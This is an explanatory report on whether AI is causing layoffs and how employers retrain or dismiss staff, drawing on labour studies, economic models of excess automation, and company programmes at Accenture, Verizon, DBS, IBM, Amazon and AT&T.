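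This gap came from hiring rather than dismissals. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found that the decline was due less to layoffs than to fewer young people moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce.

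AI may not explain the whole gap. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and demand for young graduates could have weakened for other reasons. Without adjustments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, and the researchers can't rule out that the true difference is zero. But adjusting for education could hide part of a real AI effect, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach.

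The data have other weaknesses. Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, a pattern that interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously explain. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

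Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, collected data on workers' actual use of AI, not just their exposure to it. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to government records of each worker's monthly pay and hours, then compared how adopters and non-adopters fared before and after ChatGPT's launch, a method called difference-in-differences. If two groups followed parallel trends and only one adopted AI, a later divergence suggests that AI had an effect.

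Two years after the launch, the researchers found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out any larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

It is weaker evidence about 2026 because the records stop in December 2024, before agents were widely used. Comparing workplaces with and without chatbots also misses anything that affects both. A firm without chatbots might stop hiring because its managers expect to need fewer people soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI.

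In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) looked for signs that AI was affecting employment in the US government's monthly household survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers weren't leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations any more than before. The results were broadly similar under five measures of exposure, though two showed unemployment rising slightly more among exposed workers.

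SIEPR extended the comparison into 2026 and found rises of 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. The most exposed workers still haven't done worse on this measure, but their advantage has almost disappeared. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it can't assign an occupation to a graduate who has never had a job.

### Why these results can all be true

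Announced cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026 equal about 0.1% of US jobs. Even if AI caused all of them, a study that can only rule out effects above 2% would not detect them.

Some of the research also predates the 2026 cuts. The Danish records end in 2024, and Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey in January 2026.

A large effect on young people can coexist with a small effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022. The jobs missing from that group amount to at most just over 1% of employment at these firms. That is more than ten times the 0.09% that US executives reported. Either AI explains only a small part of the missing jobs, or executives don't count jobs they never filled as lost to AI. The samples differ too, but probably not by enough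 to explain a tenfold difference.

These studies can't show whether AI caused most of the announced cuts or only a few. Most likely, AI had already taken over the work in a minority of cases, mostly in customer support and similar jobs where the employer can name both the software and the task it does. In many other cases, AI was probably one of several reasons for the cuts, or something the employer wanted to spend the money on instead. AI has probably reduced hiring more than it has increased dismissals.

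### Employers that changed their minds

An employer that cuts jobs because it believes AI can do the work can turn out to be wrong. In early 2024 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, so the software could evidently do some of the work but not all.

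Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cut completely, though it involved only 45 jobs. In July 2025 the bank said it no longer needed those customer-service staff because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Their union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them. The union could challenge the bank's claim because its members answered the phones, but many dismissed office workers have no union to do this.

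Such reversals may be fairly common. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) reports a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half. Of the US hiring managers who had cut a job because of AI, 32% said they had since rehired for the same or a similar role. In finance the figure was 44%. Robert Half makes money when companies hire, so it has an interest in this result. Even by its figures, about two-thirds of the managers had not rehired.

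The consultancy Forrester says 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. According to Stan, it also forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at significantly lower pay. *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI, at a far higher cost to the business. Both companies sell advice on decisions like these, and their forecasts differ widely. Rehiring at lower pay could still raise an employer's costs if recruitment and training cost more than the employer saves on wages.

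How an employer rehires can indicate why it made the cut. If it brings people back to the same office at the same pay, it probably overestimated the software. If it moves the jobs abroad or offers much less money, it may have wanted cheaper labour from the start. A job staying cut doesn't prove that AI is doing the work, because customers may be waiting longer or the remaining staff may be working later.

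Evidence from reversals also goes out of date quickly. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank relied on software from 2024 and 2025, and an employer that failed to automate customer support with that software might succeed with the AI agents available in late 2026.

### What the cause changes for retraining

A dismissed worker's need for a new occupation depends on whether other employers are still hiring for her old one. They may well be if her company cut her post because it had over-hired or wanted money for data centres. SIEPR cites data from the jobs site Indeed showing that postings for software developers, who are highly exposed to AI, grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. An experienced developer who loses her job in an "AI" layoff may need help with her job search and money to live on until she finds a post. A year-long course in another field would take up a year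 she could spend job-hunting and might waste skills that employers still want. Her search could still be slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates had fallen since 2022 across all age groups, in both more and less exposed jobs.

If AI agents can answer most billing questions at any company, the billing clerk's next employer would probably automate the same work, so she has a much stronger reason to reskill.

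A 23-year-old who can't get a first office job may have all the formal knowledge the work requires, but he lacks experience. A paid placement would probably help him more than another classroom course, which wouldn't supply that experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers had gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice.

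A public agency that accepted the reasons given in layoff announcements could send all three people to the same course. Recent hiring in each person's occupation would be a better guide to choosing their retraining than the employer's stated reason.

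## Why would a firm dismiss staff instead of retraining them?

A company whose software now answers most billing questions may still have a vacancy on the team that renews customers' contracts. It can train a billing clerk for that job, or dismiss her and hire someone who already knows the work. The choice depends on what each option costs and whether the company will keep the benefit of the training.

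### Who gains from the training

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which makes her more productive only at the firm that provides it. For example, a course in negotiating contracts is general training, while learning the company's own pricing rules is specific training.

Becker argued that a firm has no reason to pay for general training if employers compete freely for workers. If a course raised the value of the clerk's work from $60,000 to $72,000 a year, other companies would offer her up to $12,000 more, and her employer would have to match them or lose her. Either way, her employer would get no return on the course. Becker concluded that workers pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. Firms will pay towards specific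 training, because no rival would pay the clerk more for knowing her current employer's pricing rules.

Much retraining for AI teaches general skills. Any company with similar software can use a clerk who knows how to check an AI agent's replies, so her employer may be unwilling to pay for skills she could take to another firm. She could in theory offer to work for less during the course, but she may not be able to cover her rent on half her salary, and banks seldom lend against future wages. As a result, a worthwhile course may not happen.

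Yet firms often do pay for general training. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tried to explain why German employers bear part of the cost of apprenticeships that teach widely used skills. They argued that an employer knows how good its own workers are, while other firms have to guess. Rivals suspect that a job applicant may be someone her employer was happy to lose, so they offer less than a good worker is worth. Her employer can then also pay her less than she is worth and recover the cost of training. In later work, they added other reasons why training may raise productivity more than pay, including the cost of finding a new job and minimum wages.

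If a course makes the clerk's work worth $12,000 more a year and her pay rises by only $6,000, the company keeps the other $6,000. Training that costs $24,000 then pays for itself in four years if she stays that long. At the average US quit rate of 2% a month, only about 38% of employees would. The new job also has to last four years. If AI takes over contract renewals after two, the company will have recovered only half the cost of the training.

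### A retrain-or-replace calculation

Suppose the clerk costs the company $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $5,000 a month, and needs four months of full-time training to join the renewals team. There is a 30% chance that she won't be good enough after the training, in which case the company has to dismiss her and hire someone anyway. An experienced recruit would do the job equally well for the same pay. These numbers are invented.

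| | Retrain the clerk | Dismiss her and hire |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits during training | $20,000 | |
| Course fee | $4,000 | |
| Severance | | $12,000 |
| Recruitment | | $12,000 |
| New hire's first weeks at low output | | $6,000 |
| Cost if all goes well | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| 30% chance of paying the $30,000 as well | $9,000 | |
| Expected cost | $33,000 | $30,000 |

Retraining is cheaper if it works, but with the risk of failure included, dismissal costs $3,000 less on average. The company would retrain her if it thought the chance of failure was below 20%, or if the course took three months instead of four. New hires can fail too, and if one in ten did, the two options would cost almost the same.

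The cost comparison depends heavily on severance, which US federal law doesn't require. A company that paid none would spend $18,000 to replace the clerk and an expected $29,400 to retrain her.

In many AI-attributed cuts, the employer has no vacancy to fill. Keeping someone with no work to do would cost $60,000 a year, compared with a single severance payment of $12,000, so no plausible change in the cost of training would make retraining cheaper than dismissal.

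Banerjee and Wang (2026) point out in *The Reverse Big Push* that a firm has to pay salaries whether or not customers come, but typically pays for AI by the query, so its AI bill falls when sales do. This makes a retrained employee a riskier commitment than the table suggests, particularly for a company that expects a bad year.

The company's calculation also leaves out losses to others. The $30,000 doesn't include the clerk's lost income if she spends years earning $10,000 less than before, or the sales other businesses lose because she has less to spend.

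### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models those lost sales with N identical firms that sell the same product and have L jobs each. A worker costs w and an AI system that does the same job costs c, so automating a job saves s = w − c. Each firm chooses α, the share of its jobs to automate, and dismisses the workers who held those jobs.

Some jobs are harder to automate than others. The model represents this with an integration cost of (k/2)α² per job in the firm, where α is the share of jobs automated and a higher k means AI is harder to fit into the work. Automating one more job therefore costs little at first and more as α rises.

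Dismissed workers recover a share η of their lost income w through new jobs, benefits or other payments, so each is left with (1 − η)w less. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product, so the industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales for every job that any firm automates.

Because the firms are identical, they divide the industry's sales equally, and a firm that automates a job bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest. The firm keeps automating until the integration cost of one more job, kα, equals the saving minus its own share of the lost sales:

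kα = s − ℓ/N, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could decide together, they would count all of the lost sales, and the rate that maximised their total profit would be:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

This jointly best rate is the one that would make the owners richest, and it takes no account of workers' welfare. Both rates measure the share of its jobs that a firm automates, so they lie between 0 and 1.

The first formula doesn't include rivals' decisions. A firm loses sales when its rivals automate, but it can't prevent that by automating less itself, so its most profitable choice stays the same. If every firm promised to automate less, the agreement would fail because each would earn more by breaking it.

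In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income. If the wage w is 1, the saving s is 0.70 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so each firm automates 0.70/k of its jobs, twice the 0.35/k that would be best for the firms collectively.

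If k is 1, the firms automate 70% of jobs instead of 35%. They save 49% of their original wage bill, but spend half of the savings on integration and lose the other half through lower sales, so their profits are the same as if no firm had automated. Automating 35% of jobs would have raised profits by about 6% of the original wage bill.

Firms with fewer competitors would automate a smaller share of their jobs. In a market with two firms, each would automate 52.5% of its jobs, while a monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

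The factor of two holds only if k is greater than s. If AI is so easy to integrate that k is 0.3, both formulas give more than 100%, so firms would automate every job whether they decided separately or together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading this as good news, since the gap closes only because dismissing everyone is then the best choice even for the firms jointly.

### What retraining changes in the model

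Retraining raises η if it helps dismissed workers recover more of their income. The table keeps the other numbers the same, with k at 1 and very many firms.

| Share of lost income recovered (η) | Lost sales per job (ℓ) | Firms automate | Jointly best rate | Ratio | Workers' total income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 51% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 72% |
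| 1.00 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 1.0 | 100% |

Doubling η from 0.30 to 0.60 doesn't change how many people firms dismiss, but dismissals do less damage to sales. This raises the jointly best rate, which cuts the ratio from 2 to 1.4. With ten firms instead of very many, better retraining would slightly increase automation, from 66.5% to 68% of jobs, because each firm would lose fewer customers by dismissing its staff.

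In this model, retraining prevents none of the job losses, but it can repair much of the harm to people who lose their jobs. It raises the workers' total income from 51% to 72% of what it would have been without automation.

The gap closes only when η reaches 1, meaning that dismissed workers, including those who never find another job, recover all their lost income on average. Programme A, the short course in the earlier invented example, would raise η only from 0.56 to 0.64. The jointly best rate would rise from 48% to 52%, still well short of 70%.

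If retraining led to better-paid jobs than the ones people had lost, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little, since each dismissal would increase customer spending across the whole industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this could happen, for example through skilled work on data centres and energy, but they note that workers displaced in past waves have had large and lasting losses.

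Who pays also matters, and the table assumes that the money comes from outside the firm. If the employer had to pay severance worth 20% of the wage for each job it automated, its saving would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and it would automate 50% of jobs instead of 70%. Requiring the employer to contribute to each dismissed worker's retraining would discourage dismissals in the same way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated job, which also works by reducing the saving.

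### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes identical firms, but real firms differ in size, and one with 40% of an industry's sales would bear roughly 40% of the sales losses it causes. The model therefore predicts the most excess automation in industries with many small competitors. It is less useful for explaining cuts at companies as dominant as Amazon.

The example assumes fixed wages, but pay might fall as dismissed workers compete for the remaining jobs, which would make automation less attractive. If wages fell by a fifth, firms would automate 50% of jobs, while the best rate for firms as a group would be 22%. The gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 28. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that falling wages would eliminate the gap only if they dropped close to the cost of the AI, which would leave workers very poor.

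Other extensions of the model mostly lead to the same conclusion. Letting new firms enter the market doesn't solve the problem, and owners' spending narrows the gap without closing it. More productive AI widens the gap, because each firm also hopes to take sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

The most doubtful assumption is that workers spend half their income on one industry's product. Support staff at a business-software company, for example, buy almost none of its software. If that share (λ) is 0.05 instead of 0.5, firms automate only about 5% more than the rate that is best for them jointly. Most of the spending would then be lost by supermarkets, landlords and car dealers, and a software company would ignore their losses even if it had no competitors.

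Treating all consumer businesses as one industry would make a λ of 0.5 more reasonable, but a central bank can respond when spending falls across the whole economy. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy where automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of it. If policy doesn't react, the economy can fall into a slump with high unemployment. If the central bank maintains full employment, AI produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

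Fornaro and Wolf find that this rescue raises inflation at first, and that the central bank may later need interest rates below zero. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, add that a central bank can't direct its help to the part of the economy where AI is displacing people. Lower interest rates might create plenty of jobs in construction but few for billing clerks, who would then need retraining to benefit.

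In the model, a fall in prices is also purely a loss. In the basic version, firms produce and sell as much as before, but at a lower price because workers have less to spend. Part of the firms' lost revenue is therefore a gain to their customers, but the jointly best rate is calculated without counting that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the damage is still real when the economy is slow to redirect the lost spending. They also say that displacement is not yet large enough for their mechanism to be easy to detect. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the sign of it, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits.

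Banerjee and Wang give the closest published response. They agree that one firm's payroll supports other firms' sales but reach a different conclusion. In their model, local service firms such as law practices and design studios all use AI already. Each decides whether to keep a full team, which earns a higher margin on every sale, or to replace part of it. When other firms keep their teams, the market is larger and the higher margin is worth more, so a firm's best choice depends on what the others do.

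Suppose a full team costs $1 million a year, automation would save $560,000 of that, and a firm with a full team earns an extra 20 cents on each dollar of sales. If every firm keeps its team, each has sales of $3 million. The team then brings in an extra $600,000, more than automation would save, so no firm gains by automating. If every firm automates and workers had spent 60% of their pay locally, each firm's sales fall by $336,000. A full team would then bring in only about $533,000 extra, less than the $560,000 saved, so no firm would rebuild one on its own. Both situations are stable, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams.

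Retraining could change employers' decisions in this version. If the dismissed workers quickly found local jobs that replaced half their lost pay, sales would recover to about $2.83 million and a team would bring in about $566,000 extra. That is just enough for a firm to rebuild its team even if no other firm did. But both situations are stable only within a narrow range, when automation saves between about $536,000 and $600,000. Outside that range, a firm's choice doesn't depend on what other firms do. Banerjee and Wang find that flexible wages narrow the range. Local ownership of the firms can widen it, because payments for AI leave the area even when the firms are locally owned.

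Neither model has been fitted to data on actual layoffs. Both show how dismissals that make sense for each firm could harm all of them, but better retraining would lead firms to dismiss fewer people in only one of the models.

### Jobs that disappear without a dismissal

Both models assume that employers make room for AI by removing people from existing jobs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, used a computer simulation of 300 people and 25 firms to separate dismissals from reduced hiring. In the simulation, AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people, and firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job. Firms can also add positions when they expect more work to be profitable.

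A firm dismisses a person if a capable AI system is available and the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal. In the main version of the model, AI costs 70% of the human wage. With the wage set at 1, the firm saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and dismissal costs 2, so firms dismiss people. This is a cruder form of the retrain-or-replace calculation because it leaves out the option to retrain.

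On average over 30 runs, 12.2 fewer people had jobs at the end than in the same simulation without AI. Fofanah then raised the dismissal cost to 8, which effectively banned dismissals by making them unprofitable. AI still left 5.0 fewer people in work, because it took vacancies that people would otherwise have filled. Allowing dismissals accounted for the other 7.2.

Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and all but about four of them had jobs again by the end. Finding work for those four would make up at most a third of the 12.2 missing jobs. A programme open only to dismissed workers would therefore miss most of the people who were out of work at the end because of AI.

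In the simulation, employment fell furthest when AI cost as much as a person. Firms then had no reason to dismiss anybody, yet 27.7 fewer people had jobs. Cheap AI had encouraged firms to expand to 312 positions, some of which went to people, but at equal cost they expanded to only 277. This result deserves little weight as a forecast, because the simulation gives AI an unlimited supply of tireless applicants while people struggle to find openings. Real employers don't wait for software to apply for jobs. The simulation also fixes wages, and Fofanah says the numbers don't describe any real labour market.

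The smaller hiring effect is easier to believe because it fits the US payroll records on young workers. A company could retrain every employee whose job it automated and still stop recruiting graduates.

Job losses in the simulation depended mostly on how much more customers bought when prices fell. Employment fell by 21.6 people when demand responded weakly and by at most 2.2 when it responded strongly. AI did about a third of the work in every case. Where demand grew enough, firms created new positions for AI and kept most of their people. Retraining is therefore more likely to raise total employment if it prepares people for expanding work than if it adds applicants for a fixed number of openings.

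## What retraining do firms offer when they cut jobs, and who receives it?

The largest company training programmes are for people who keep their jobs. A company that lays off a billing clerk is more likely to give her severance pay and help with her job search than a place in one of these programmes, though it sometimes includes access to online courses. To judge an offer of retraining, she would need to know whether she is eligible, what the course teaches, how much the company will spend on her, whether she can study on paid time and what happened to earlier trainees. Companies usually announce who is eligible and what they will teach, but they seldom publish what happened to the trainees.

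### Accenture and the "viable path"

Accenture, which helps other companies adopt new technology, has been unusually frank about whom it won't retrain. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that upskilling was the firm's main strategy, but that it was "exiting on a compressed timeline" people for whom reskilling was "not a viable path for the skills we need" (Accenture, *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2025). She told an analyst that the firm was removing these people so that it could bring in more of the skills it needed. Accenture expected its total headcount to rise over the following year.

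Sweet did not explain how Accenture decided who had no viable path. Some of these people may have been unable to learn the new work, and others may only have needed more time. She said that demand for new skills was arriving faster than in earlier technology shifts, which suggests that time mattered. In the invented retrain-or-replace example, one extra month of training made dismissal cheaper. Someone Accenture judged not worth retraining might therefore still do well on a longer public course.

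Accenture expected its six-month restructuring to cost $865 million and save more than $1 billion, which it planned to reinvest in the business and its staff. It later put the final cost at $923 million, of which $628 million was severance. The other $295 million was a fall in the value of assets, mostly linked to the sale of two businesses it had bought earlier, so the total is more than Accenture spent on cutting jobs.

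The number of people Accenture dismissed is unclear. People Matters reports that the firm cut 11,419 jobs in the quarter to August 2025. Its headcount fell by about the same amount, from 791,000 to 779,000, so the figure is probably the net change after dismissals, resignations and new hires. The number of dismissals could be quite different. A year later Accenture had about 814,000 employees, up 35,000 from August 2025, though the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people it had dismissed.

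Accenture spent $1 billion on training in its 2025 financial year and delivered about 47 million hours of it, according to its *How our people power our business*. That is about $1,280 and 60 hours per employee. By September 2025, more than 550,000 people, or about 70% of the workforce, had learned the fundamentals of generative AI. Learning the fundamentals would rarely be enough to qualify someone for a different occupation.

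Accenture had 40,000 AI and data specialists in the 2023 financial year and about 77,000 in 2025. This headcount is a better sign of whether training led to specialist jobs than the number of people on courses. But Accenture also recruits specialists and bought 23 companies in 2025, so the increase doesn't show how many specialists used to do other work at the firm.

### Verizon's fund for people who leave

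Verizon, the American telephone company, is one of the few large employers to set up a training fund specifically for people it dismisses. Schulman (2025), in *Internal announcement from Verizon CEO Dan Schulman*, told staff on 20 November that the company would cut more than 13,000 employees and had created a $20 million Reskilling and Career Transition Fund for those leaving. Lightwave's *Verizon to slash over 13K employees as part of customer-focused mission* gives the same figures.

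Verizon did not clearly attribute these job cuts to AI. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Schulman blamed a cost structure that left too little to invest in what the company offers customers. He did mention changes in technology when he introduced the fund.

Verizon's $20 million fund comes to at most about $1,540 for each of the more than 13,000 workers dismissed. The billing clerk in the earlier example needed a $4,000 course and $20,000 in pay and benefits while she studied. A share that size would cover less than two-fifths of her course fee, or about nine days of her pay and benefits. Accenture spends nearly as much on training each employee every year.

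Verizon's *Reskilling and career transition fund* lists more than 30,000 self-paced online courses, over 80 professional certificate programmes, a Google certificate in AI and individual coaching on using AI. Verizon buys access to courses in bulk, so each dollar may pay for more training than it would if one person bought her own. Former employees can also get outplacement help. Only eligible former staff in the United States can take the certificates, and only until December 2026, about a year after the cuts. Live AI classes are first come, first served, and people who stop logging in can lose their course licences.

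Verizon's fund could help a clerk who already knows which certificate she needs, but it would do less for someone who has to choose a new occupation and support a family while she trains. Verizon's description of the fund mentions no living allowance and gives no figures for how many people finished a course or found work.

Lightwave, citing Reuters, reports that an earlier voluntary departure programme for 4,800 Verizon employees led to a charge of nearly $2 billion. That is about a hundred times the size of the fund, for little more than a third as many people, although the charge may include more than payments to those who left. Severance can also help with retraining if it is large enough to cover rent while someone studies.

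### Redeployment at DBS

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, tries to move staff into new roles before their old ones disappear. Its head of human resources, Lee Yan Hong, described the policy as "save people, not jobs", according to finews.asia's *DBS Reskills 11,000 Staff as AI Reshapes Banking Jobs*.

*Speech by Minister for Trade and Industry* (Tan, 2026) describes 12 changes that the bank DBS has made to the way parts of its business operate, each of which redesigned jobs and moved or retrained staff. In private banking, for example, AI took over routine tasks from relationship managers' assistants. DBS turned the assistants' job into a "Client Enablement Partner" role, which involves coordinating clients' more complex requests and looking for new business. This resembles the billing clerk's move to contract renewals, in which she would keep her knowledge of the company and its customers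 while doing less of the work that software can do.

DBS filled 45% of its vacancies with internal candidates in 2025, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks DBS, OCBC & UOB cut over 2,800 jobs in 2025* (2026). The figure shows that staff can move within the bank, but it could include ordinary promotions and moves by people whose old jobs were never at risk. To measure redeployment, DBS would have to count how many employees lost their roles to AI and how many of them got another job at the bank.

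DBS's training figures are also hard to interpret. In February 2025 it had identified about 13,000 employees for upskilling or reskilling, and more than 10,000 had started, according to Human Resources Online. In its later annual report, DBS wrote that it had "identified" over 11,000 employees for deeper training because AI was changing their roles significantly. In August 2026 finews.asia reported that more than 11,000 had already undergone upskilling. It also reported that all 14,800 of the bank's employees in Singapore had basic AI skills, but Tan said that month that a new agreement would achieve this. None of these sources gives the number of employees who moved to a different occupation.

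The promise to protect jobs seems to apply mainly to permanent staff. DBS expected AI to reduce its need to renew contracts for about 4,000 temporary and contract staff over three years, and said permanent employees would not be affected. The Independent reports that the bank has 8,000 to 9,000 temporary and contract workers, so nearly half could lose their jobs through non-renewal rather than dismissal. Piyush Gupta, then chief executive, said he was "struggling to create jobs" for the first time in 15 years.

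DBS's total headcount fell by 1,624 in 2025, to 39,721. The bank attributed this mainly to merging businesses in India and Taiwan, along with natural attrition and contracts it did not renew. Those contracts could include work that AI took over, but the bank did not name AI as a reason.

Singapore's government subsidises job redesign and training, which makes redeployment cheaper for employers. Under the agreement of August 2026, the Institute of Banking and Finance, an industry body, accredits the bank's AI courses so that other employers will recognise them. This makes the courses general training in Becker's sense, the kind for which public money matters most.

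### More jobs at IBM, but perhaps for other people

In 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI and automation could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office roles, or roughly 7,800 jobs, within five years. Fortune (2023) reports that IBM planned to make some of these cuts by not replacing people who left. Two years later Krishna said AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources employees, while IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople and its total employment had risen (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*).

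IBM's total could have grown this way even if all those human resources employees had left. A payroll specialist can't usually become a programmer without long training, and Krishna did not say that any of those employees had done so. In November 2025 IBM began laying off thousands of workers, days after promising to hire more graduates, according to *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real* (Fore, 2025). Jobs for new graduates are little use to experienced employees who have just been laid off.

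### Amazon's training and its corporate cuts

Amazon's training pledges are among the largest any employer has made. In 2019 it promised $700 million to train 100,000 US employees by 2025, or $7,000 each. In 2021 it raised the pledge to $1.2 billion for 300,000 people, which lowered the average to $4,000. Its best-known programme, Career Choice, pays tuition for hourly staff, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery. It covers training for some occupations outside Amazon, so a warehouse worker can use it to leave for a job in health care.

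Amazon's 2025 and 2026 job cuts affected corporate staff, so Career Choice was mostly not for them. Amazon gave most of them 90 days to look for another job inside the company and told its recruiters to favour internal candidates. Those who didn't find one could get severance and outplacement. A 90-day search can lead to another job only if the company has a vacancy for work the employee can already do or learn quickly.

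Another Amazon programme, the Technical Academy, taught employees without technical backgrounds to become software engineers. Amazon later laid off engineers along with other corporate staff. Retraining can therefore move someone into a new occupation without protecting them from the next round of cuts.

Amazon publishes how many people have taken part in its training. To judge whether the programmes protected workers, outsiders would also need to know how many participants changed jobs, what they earned afterwards and how similar employees fared without training.

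### What happened at AT&T

AT&T, another American telephone company, began a large retraining drive in 2013 as its business moved from cables and hardware to software. *AT&T's Talent Overhaul* (2016), by the AT&T executive John Donovan and Cathy Benko, reports that the company had spent $250 million on employee education and professional development since 2013, and that about 140,000 employees were training for newly created roles. That is roughly $1,800 per trainee, not counting more than $30 million a year in tuition aid.

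Quentin Hardy reported in the New York Times in 2016 that AT&T employees had to take retraining classes in their own time and sometimes pay for them. Randall Stephenson, then the company's chief executive, said people who didn't spend five to ten hours a week learning online would make themselves obsolete. Finding those hours would be harder for a parent of young children or someone with a second job than for a colleague with free evenings.

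Donovan and Benko reported that in the first five months of 2016, AT&T employees who were retraining filled half of the technology management jobs and received 47% of promotions in the technology department. But the 140,000 people retraining made up about half of AT&T's workforce at the time. If about half of the technology staff were also retraining, they would have received about half of the promotions even if the courses had made no difference.

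AT&T had about 243,000 employees at the end of 2013 and 141,000 at the end of 2024, a fall of 42%. It bought DirecTV and Time Warner in between, but had separated from both by 2022, so they don't explain much of the difference. The retraining drive didn't preserve the company's total number of jobs. It may still have saved some, or helped people who left find better work elsewhere, but we can't tell from headcount figures.

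### How the offers compare

The table compares the main programmes. Averages for the money use everyone the employer meant to cover, not only those who took a course.

| Programme | Who is eligible | What it teaches | Money per person | Paid study time | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | People staying | AI basics, technical and other skills | About $1,280 a year | Not stated | Training hours, people trained, number of AI and data staff |
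| Verizon | People leaving | Online courses, certificates, job-search skills | At most about $1,540 in total | No allowance announced | None with the fund's description |
| DBS | People staying | AI basics, skills for redesigned jobs | Not stated | Not stated | People identified or trained, share of vacancies filled internally |
| Amazon (2021 pledge) | Existing US employees, many of them hourly | Various trades and technical skills | About $4,000 | Varies by programme | Number of participants |
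| AT&T (from 2013) | People staying | Software, data and other technical skills | About $1,800 over some three years, plus tuition help | Mostly no | Enrolments, some promotions and job moves |

The amounts cover different periods, and none is an estimate of what one person needs to change occupation. IBM is not included because its public account of the human resources cuts describes hiring but no retraining programme.

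P&G's product-supply cuts run until 2030, so it can still retrain people before it cuts their jobs. Companies that dismiss staff within weeks can't do this, and their former workers must weigh any offer of retraining against an urgent need for a new income.

### Industry training pledges

Some employers also promise to train people who have never worked for them. In 2024 Cisco, Accenture, Google, IBM, Microsoft and four other companies formed a consortium on AI and technology jobs, with goals that together cover more than 95 million people over ten years. A laid-off worker could take one of their free courses but would have no more claim than anyone else to a place or to a job afterwards.

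Most such pledges count people reached, but Accenture (2025) goes further in its annual report on its wider impact. It reported that about 2.5 million people in programmes supported by its Learning to Earning scheme had gained skills useful for employment, and that more than 190,000 had received support in finding a job or starting a business. The second group is about 8% the size of the first, and people who received support in finding a job did not necessarily get one.

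### How often employers retrain

Surveys suggest that firms using AI retrain workers much more often than they lay them off. The New York Fed's August 2026 survey found this among service firms. Among manufacturers using AI, more than 20% had also retrained staff because of it and none had laid anyone off, according to Liberty Street Economics.

The layoff figure for service firms was low from 2024 to 2026, but it varied. It was 10% in 2024, according to the New York Fed, so the rise from 1% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 may not be the start of a trend.

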